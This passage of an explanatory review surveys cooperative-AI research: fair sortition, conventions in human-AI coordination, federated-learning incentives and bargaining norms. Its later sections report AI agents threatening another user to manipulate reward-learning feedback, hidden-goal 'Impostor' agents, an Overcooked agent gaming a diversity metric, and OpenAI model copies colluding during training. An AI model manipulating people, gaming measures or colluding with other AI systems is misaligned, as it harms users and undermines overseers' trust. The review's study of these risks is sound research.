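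The first objection remains. Mok's *How algorithms can strengthen democracy* describes a seminar where Procaccia suggested estimating how likely different people are to volunteer and correcting for it. He had shown this to work only in a simulation, and an estimate based on recorded characteristics would still miss differences of opinion among people who share those characteristics.

Leximin also rewards lying. In the example, a graduate man who claims to have no degree raises his chance of selection from 12.5% to 43%, and if he wins a seat, the panel has two graduates. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) argue that this happens because Leximin disregards high chances. Their alternative, Goldilocks, minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance over the average and the average over the lowest. In the example it would set *p* to 1/2,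 which cuts the highest chance from 75% to 50% but leaves each graduate woman with only 8.3%.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a newer method with a different aim, which is to choose evenly among all valid panels. Leximin's lottery uses only a few panels, which can make one volunteer's selection depend on another's and reduces the variety of people on a panel. When De Azevedo and Gölz removed one quota, such as age, to see whether panels would satisfy it by chance, Leximin often had no chance of producing a panel that did, and the new method did better. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases, and they plan to offer it on Panelot. However, the method is less fair to individuals. Across 47 cases, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. Other research addresses the stages before and after the draw. *City Sampling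 for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) covers where to send invitations, and *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) covers replacements for members who drop out.

### Rules of the task and habits of a partner

Two people who often work together can settle on a convention of their own, without the rule open to everyone's inspection that an assembly of strangers needs. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford spoke about how machines could also settle on conventions. Her abstract for *The Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Interaction* covers language, then actions, including those of partners with very many possible movements, and finally road traffic.

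The research on language uses a game in which one player repeatedly describes pictures to another. People shorten their descriptions as they go, until a phrase such as "the dinosaur" is enough. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) had a model keep learning during the game, so that it communicated more accurately and efficiently with its partner over time.

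*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) uses basketball to illustrate conventions for actions. A player who joins a new team can already dribble and only has to learn the team's signals. A machine that keeps both kinds of knowledge in one network may have to relearn much of the game with every new partner. Sadigh's team therefore gave its agent one module for each task and one for each partner. Both modules rate every possible action, and the agent multiplies the two ratings to get its policy.

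Suppose two players each pull one of four levers without talking, and they score only if both pull lever 2 or both pull lever 4. The task module rates these two levers at 0.5 each and the others at 0, which rules the others out. The partner module breaks the tie. For a partner who prefers lever 4, it might rate lever 2 at 0.1, lever 4 at 0.4 and the useless levers at 0.25 each. Multiplying the two modules' ratings gives 0.05 for lever 2 and 0.2 for lever 4, so the agent pulls lever 4 80% of the time.

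Multiplication alone would not separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the partner modules could also learn the rules. The researchers therefore penalised the task module for differing from the agent's average behaviour across all its training partners. If half the partners prefer each of the two good levers, that average is an even split, which reflects the rules but no partner's habits. The agent keeps its task module as a starting point and begins a new partner module when it meets a new partner, and it keeps its partner modules when the task changes.

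This works only if partners carry their habits from one task to the next. Shih and colleagues tested this assumption on 23 pairs of people who played a lever game and then a changed version. When two levers were equally good, pairs coordinated much better on their first try if those levers had also been the good ones before.

The team then tried its agent on three tasks. The first was a lever game with eight levers. In the second, two players rebuild a pattern of one red and one blue block on a two-by-two grid. Only the first player sees the pattern, and she can move only the red block, so her moves have to show her partner where the blue one goes. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab's blog, she first puts the red block horizontally opposite where the blue block belongs. This is one of 24 ways to match four red positions with four blue ones, and all of them work equally well if both players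 know which one she is using. The third task was a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with one colour and five ranks.

The agent with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than agents with one shared network, agents with modules but no penalty, and a standard method for fast adaptation. In the lever and block games, it also did better than the modular agent without the penalty when the task changed but the partners were familiar. The researchers did not run that test for Hanabi because they saw no simple way to change the rules while keeping the conventions intact. Nearly all the partners were programs with fixed habits, and the agent always knew which partner it had. The results are therefore better evidence for the division into modules than for the claim that such an agent could work with people, who also change their habits in response to it.

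### Strangers in the kitchen and talkative language models

Two AI agents that train together can match human experts at Overcooked, a cooking game, but coordinate poorly when one of them has to play with a person. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh address this in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) by training agents that follow many different conventions and then using those agents as practice partners. They count two conventions as different if agents that follow them score badly together.

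An agent can cheat on that measure by putting a plate in an odd place at the start and then stopping work if its partner does not give the expected reply. The low score makes an old convention look new. To prevent this, the team starts some games with a mixture of moves by the usual partner and a stranger, then lets the usual partner finish. An agent that sees a strange opening can't tell who will play the rest, so it loses points if it stops working. In a study with human players, only this method scored above 3.25, the average that people got with an expert human partner. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so another study could easily find no significant difference.

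Language models don't seem to develop shorthand with new conversation partners. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, asked models to describe everyday objects to a listener over six rounds without naming the objects. Off-the-shelf models did not settle on short, stable descriptions. The team then trained open models on examples from 2,000 television scripts, in which characters mention something at length and later refer to it briefly. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game, and the listener, itself a language model, became more accurate. In the comparison with humans, people look more consistent than they should, because the team excluded the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, some of whom had misread the instructions.

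Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds but used about 129 words a round, while human pairs used about 21. The agents also used much the same words as their partners, which looks like a convention. To test this, the researchers compared one agent's descriptions with those of an agent from a different pair that had described the same shape. The wording overlapped just as much, so the similarity came from what the agents had in common before they were paired. Among people, the overlap was clearly greater between real partners.

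The agents had less opportunity to develop names, since their sessions lasted 20 rounds on average, compared with 78 for people. But Hua and colleagues found the same lack of shorthand in other models and with more repetition. Long descriptions also make sense if nothing penalizes length, and they work with any partner. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models form conventions only if training rewards both success and short messages, the two conditions in the title of *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025). This evidence suggests that the agents lacked shorthand at least partly because of what developers reward.

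### Steering traffic with some of the cars

Sadigh's abstract extends conventions to the routes that large numbers of drivers settle on. A textbook example shows how autonomous cars could shorten the average trip. One road always takes an hour, and another takes an hour multiplied by the share of cars on it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and the trip takes an hour. If a planner controls half the cars and sends them down the first road, the other drivers need only 30 minutes, and the average falls to 45 minutes.

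Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, used reinforcement learning to find such routes in networks where human drivers keep reacting selfishly to congestion. "Convention" is a loose term here, since selfish drivers can reach such an equilibrium without any understanding between them. Incentives are also a problem. In the textbook case, the passengers in the planner's cars still spend an hour on the road, so they might well prefer to drive themselves.

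### Who collects the data

Nika Haghtalab of UC Berkeley addressed the same problem in the last invited talk, the only live one. In federated learning, a server sends a model to many participants, such as hospitals or phones. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns the updated model, and the server averages the results. In the abstract for *Collaborative Machine Learning: Training and Incentives*, Haghtalab asks how such a system can help participants with different goals and how they can fairly share the work of collecting data.

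In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) assume that every participant wants to reach a certain accuracy while collecting as little data as possible. An arrangement is stable if everyone reaches their goal and nobody could still reach it by collecting less while the others' contributions stayed the same. It is envy-free if nobody could swap workloads with someone who collects less and still reach their goal.

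Suppose a hospital and four clinics each need the equivalent of 100 of their own patient records. A hospital record counts as half a record for each clinic, and a clinic record counts as half a record for the hospital but as nothing for the other clinics.

| Arrangement | Hospital collects | Each clinic collects | Total collected | Value to hospital | Value to each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
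| Cheapest | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Hospital cuts back | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Stable | 0 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 |

The group needs the fewest records when it uses the hospital's, because each one helps everybody. But the hospital needs only half of them itself, so it would collect fewer and the clinics would not have enough. In the only stable arrangement, the clinics collect all the records, and the group needs twice as many. That arrangement is also envy-free, since a clinic that swapped places with the hospital would get a value of only 50.

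Blum and colleagues prove that the gap can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of participants. With 100 clinics and records worth a tenth as much to the other side, the smallest total is 1,000 records and the stable total is 10,000. They also show that a stable arrangement always exists if each participant's own data steadily improves its result and the effect of everyone else's data is limited. When the benefits simply add up, as in the example, the contributors in the best stable arrangement provide the least data that meets their own group's needs, and everybody else contributes nothing.

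Stability can fail if participants choose between collecting one sample and collecting none. In the paper's counterexample, three participants sit in a circle, and each reaches her goal if she or the person before her collects a sample. If any two collect, all three reach their goals, but one of the collectors always sits right after the other and can stop. The third participant then falls short and has to start, which lets the other collector stop, and the cycle repeats forever.

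The team also tested two training methods on handwritten letters, with four participants who each wanted 70% accuracy. Under federated averaging, the standard method, all of them contribute equally. A participant who secretly used only a quarter of her data still had a 94% chance of reaching her goal. Under a method that shifts work towards those who have not yet reached their goals, her chance was 45%, which makes that method closer to stable but not fully so. The analysis assumes that nobody values accuracy beyond their goal, whereas a real hospital might collect more data for a better model.

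Payment could make the cheapest arrangement workable. If each clinic paid the hospital the cost of collecting 60 records, the hospital would receive 240 for collecting 200. Each clinic would spend 60 instead of 100, so all five participants would be 40 better off than in the stable arrangement. Blum and colleagues cite earlier research on markets for data and on dividing credit among those who supply it, but their own model doesn't include payments. A payment scheme would also have to stop a clinic from leaving the other three to pay, which the server could do by withholding the finished model from anyone who hasn't paid.

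## The panel, the papers and the problem of conflicting norms

Kalesha Bullard moderated an hour of live discussion in the afternoon on the main open questions of cooperative AI, which the organisers hoped would stimulate future research. The panellists were Allan Dafoe; Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon, who combines machine learning with game theory; Chris Amato of Northeastern, who works on planning for teams of robots; and Elizabeth Adams, an AI ethics adviser affiliated with Stanford. NeurIPS's *(Live) Panel Discussion* page lists their names but has no abstract. There seems to be no public recording or summary of the panel or of Gillian Hadfield's closing remarks, so the papers are a better record of what researchers disagreed about.

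The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the four best papers on its workshop page. Thomas Kleine Buening and two co-authors wrote about inverse reinforcement learning (in which a system works out what somebody wants from how they act) in cooperative games. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues wrote about learners that solve complex tasks by building up knowledge over generations. Washim Uddin Mondal and colleagues applied mean field control, which simplifies a very large group of agents by replacing individuals with their average behaviour, to groups whose members differ. Luca Carminati and colleagues wrote about teams that play against an opponent and how to describe such games in terms of public information. Judging by their titles, none of the four is mainly about parties whose wishes partly conflict, though one of the other accepted papers is.

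### Two concerts and a coin

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers had tested cooperation in games that make it too easy. Most of these games resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, so two agents willing to cooperate have nothing to disagree about. But treaties and out-of-court settlements are bargaining problems, in which each side prefers a different agreement.

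Their smallest example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They could also let a fair coin decide, if both can see the result.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
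|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |

A welfare function combines everybody's payoffs into a single score. The utilitarian rule adds the payoffs, and Bach scores highest. The egalitarian rule counts only the worse-off player's payoff, and Stravinsky scores highest. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the payoffs, and the coin scores highest. All three rules are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the players swap places.

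Impartiality settles some cases. In the ordinary version of the game, the payoffs are 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, and the coin toss is acceptable under every impartial rule. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If the choice is between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, the second player would prefer the latter. But no impartial rule justifies it, because swapping the two players' payoffs gives 11 and 1, which is worse for both than 15 and 10. The lopsided game is hard because reasonable people could defend any row of the table.

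The scale used to measure each player's payoffs can also change the result. If we triple the second player's payoffs, Bach gives 4 and 3 and Stravinsky gives 2 and 6. Stravinsky now has the higher total, 8 to 7, so the utilitarian rule selects it. Bach is the better of the two concerts under the egalitarian rule, because its lower payoff is 3 and Stravinsky's is 2. Only the Nash rule still selects the fair coin. But under the Nash rule, improving the available outcomes can leave one player worse off. Stastny and colleagues compare four welfare functions on five desirable properties, and none has all five.

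### Agents that mistake fairness for cheating

Suppose two companies train agents separately, one on the utilitarian rule and the other on the egalitarian rule. The first agent always chooses Bach, the second always chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing in every round. Each company can defend its rule on principle, although the rule also happens to favour that company.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods known to produce cooperation. The first was LOLA, from a team led by Jakob Foerster, one of the workshop's organisers. A LOLA agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The second was a form of tit-for-tat in which the agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that hurts its partner as much as possible. It switches to the second policy when it detects cheating.

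In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate training runs always cooperated when they met. In the lopsided concert game, different runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate.

The team also built a richer game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on shared coins together to collect them, while each agent can collect the other coins only alone and in its own colour. Their combined payoff is highest if they always take the shared coins, but one agent gains more from them. A rule that penalises inequality therefore lets the other agent occasionally take a coin of its own colour. Some utilitarian agents treated this as cheating and punished it.

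The researchers' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If the partner seems to be following another function, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as cheating. If two such agents each pick at random between Bach and Stravinsky until they match, they lose one round on average.

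The scores in the coin game run from 0, where cooperation fails completely, to 1, the best possible result under one of the welfare functions. With a utilitarian agent in one of the two roles, the results were:

| Partner | Score |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Averse to inequality | 0.12 |
| Norm-adaptive | 0.69 |

Two norm-adaptive agents scored 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

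Unlike real negotiators, each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the team discarded some training runs in which the agents had not learned the intended behaviour. These favourable conditions make the failures more convincing but the remedy's success less convincing. An agent that has to guess its partner's rewards will find it much harder to tell a different idea of fairness from cheating. The LOLA results in the coin game are also weak evidence, because nearly all of those agents turned out egalitarian and the researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the other outcome "utilitarian".

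### Flexibility and exploitation

A flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. Suppose each company in the concert game can choose between a stubborn agent, which insists on its owner's favourite concert, and a flexible one, which accepts either. Two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time. If we ignore the rounds they lose while searching, the average payoffs are:

| | Second company: flexible | Second company: stubborn |
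|---|---|---|
| **First company: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First company: stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn, so the companies are playing a game of Chicken. Norm-adaptive agents solve the problem if both companies adopt them, but each company has a reason to let the other adopt them alone.

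Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent follows its own favourite equilibrium, so that nobody can exploit it. Then the first player cannot average more than 2 a round. If insisting on Bach earned her more than that against a partner who follows the Stravinsky equilibrium, she would have a reason to abandon that equilibrium, so it would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player cannot average more than 1. Together they get at most 3, less than in any row of the first table. An agent can do better against partners with other norms only by giving up its protection against exploitation, even if the agents can talk to each other.

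The argument concerns two parties with no authority above them. In her talk at the 2020 workshop, *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, Hadfield had argued that reciprocity and agreements between pairs cannot explain human cooperation, which also needs rules that third parties enforce. A court or a platform that required a coin toss would end the stand-off over the concert. The parties would then have a reason to fight over the platform's rules, but would have to do so only once.

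### Threats and concealed loyalties

Two other papers from the workshop deal with agents that are less honest. The first is by Francis Rhys Ward, who published a short version with two colleagues the following spring. That version, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), considers assistants that learn what their users want from the users' feedback. Safety researchers already worried that such an assistant might manipulate its own user. Ward and his colleagues point out that it might also manipulate another assistant's user, because that changes what the other assistant learns to do.

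In their example, two people each have an AI assistant and want vaccines of two types. The assistants can produce either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. Each assistant can learn which type its user prefers only if she tells it. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other person keeps her preference to herself. Her best response is to give in, so her own assistant never learns what she wanted.

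The proposed remedy is to build in the assumption that all users want similar things. Suppose a user puts weight *w* on each dose of type one and 1 − *w* on each dose of type two. Ninety doses of type one are worth 90*w* to her, while 50 doses of each type are worth 50 whatever *w* is, so she prefers the 90 doses only if *w* is above 5/9. If two users favour different types but their weights are less than 1/18 apart, both weights must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and both users do better with the mixture. The other user's honest answer therefore helps the assistant serve its own user, and a threat would make that answer uninformative.

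Rohin Shah objected, in a comment on Ward's own summary of the paper (2022), that this is a temporary solution at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its user's wishes, it no longer needs the other person's honesty and can start to threaten her. Shah was also wary of building in assumptions that might be false. Ward largely agreed and was unsure whether he endorsed the assumption himself, but he thought it was the right type of solution. The second objection seems more serious to me, because the assumption fails where the conflict is worst. Two people with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 want different vaccines, and an assistant that assumes otherwise will serve at least one of them badly.

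Kleine Buening, whose work on inverse reinforcement learning had won a spotlight in 2021, later studied a related problem in which several people rate a model's behaviour during training and may lie to steer it towards their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under existing methods a single liar can pull the model arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. Methods that give nobody a reason to lie can still produce a policy *k* times worse than the best one, where *k* is the number of raters.

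The other paper, *Hidden Agenda*, co-authored by Thore Graepel, is about teammates with hidden goals. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a game similar to the video game *Among Us*. Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one Impostor, whom they cannot identify by sight, tries to freeze them. From time to time the players vote, and anyone who gets at least half of the active players' votes goes to jail. The agents cannot talk, so they have to judge one another by their movements and votes.

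The researchers ran the training ten times, for a billion steps each. The Impostor came to dominate in five runs. The Crewmates won in the other five, mostly by voting in three and mostly by collecting fuel in two. In their successful runs, the Crewmates learned early to tell who the Impostor was. Some also learned to move in pairs, which protected them because the Impostor attacked only isolated players. Kopparapu and colleagues note that these outcomes are not strictly equilibria. One side gets ahead early, and the other then loses too quickly to learn a counter-strategy.

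Even these results depended on help during training. The agents practised guessing each player's role, and the training program corrected their guesses using the true roles. Without this practice and a related aid, the Impostor dominated in all ten runs. People looking for a disloyal agent in a real system would often not have the true roles to train with. The same five agents also played together throughout, so the Crewmates may have learned to recognise one particular Impostor's habits.

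### How the worries look now

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and more than 40 co-authors, sorts failures by what the agents want and what their designers intended. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Conflict means that agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that some other outcome would improve on for everyone. Collusion means that agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example in a market. Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that make such failures more likely:

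- information that only some agents have
- network effects, through which small changes spread
- selection pressures in training and in the market
- feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
- difficulty in making believable commitments
- goals or abilities that only the group has
- new openings for attackers

To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 driving simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers built the clash into the training, the test shows how bad such a clash can be but provides little evidence of how often it will happen.

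Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents communicate better, while conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that common standards can fix miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives. The concert game counts as conflict by this definition, even though it looks like miscoordination from outside. A common standard would solve it, but each side wants a different one.

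Most experiments on language models have used games with one obvious way to cooperate, and in these games the models often cooperate more than theory predicts for selfish players. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes tests with a game that researchers devised to study climate policy. The members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund falls short, they risk losing what they kept. Most models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when the risk was zero and paying achieved nothing.

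*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with people. Human players cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when the experimenters kept changing their partners, which left little chance to reward or punish anyone. Qwen, a Chinese model, cooperated in every round of both versions. Google's Gemma fell the most of the models, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, while Microsoft's Phi rose from 28% to 50%.

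So the worry that AI agents would be exploited fits these models well, unlike the 2021 worry that they would be too selfish. An agent that contributes its share when nothing is at stake will probably also contribute when others don't, leaving its user worse off.

Averages also hide large differences between models. In the mixed networks of *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Mistral agents cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 agents at most 37%, while Gemma3 ranged from 44% to 81% depending on how the agents were connected. These are small, older models, but *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports differences among leading Chinese models too. Those models generally leaned towards cooperation, as earlier studies had found Western models do, but otherwise their behaviour depended on which laboratory had made them. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes GPT-4 as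 especially unforgiving in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it defected for good after a single defection by its partner. Stastny and colleagues worried about differences of this kind, since a forgiving agent and an unforgiving one follow different norms about punishment.

There is less evidence on bargaining itself. According to the literature review in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), language models pick up a tendency towards fair deals from their initial training on text, but prompts that push them to maximise their own reward are associated with more unfair deals. In an older negotiation game, further training for reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. These findings fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's forecast that commercial pressure will produce tougher agents.

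*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to the 2021 experiment. The researchers steered agents towards specific ethical principles and had them negotiate over how to divide resources. They found that agents could improve an allocation by contesting it, without one side just overriding the other. This is more hopeful than the silent stand-off over the concert, though agents that are open to persuasion may also accept bad arguments.

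The worry about collusion has the most striking support, which comes from real incidents. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent cases in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual copy's chance of completing its own task. It isn't clear why. The copies may have cared about the group, or they may have shared a goal and found it easy to predict one another. The difference matters because agents that care about the group should keep cooperating when their interests diverge, while agents that only share a goal should stop.

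Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that separate such motives by changing one condition at a time, such as whether the other agent will learn who helped it. In their simulation, each agent earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for its computing. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. One agent starts with 9 credits and another with 20, and the first must choose which tasks each of them will do. Leading models cooperated for markedly different reasons. Their behaviour also changed greatly with the wording of the task, so a model that helps others in this simulation may not do so elsewhere.
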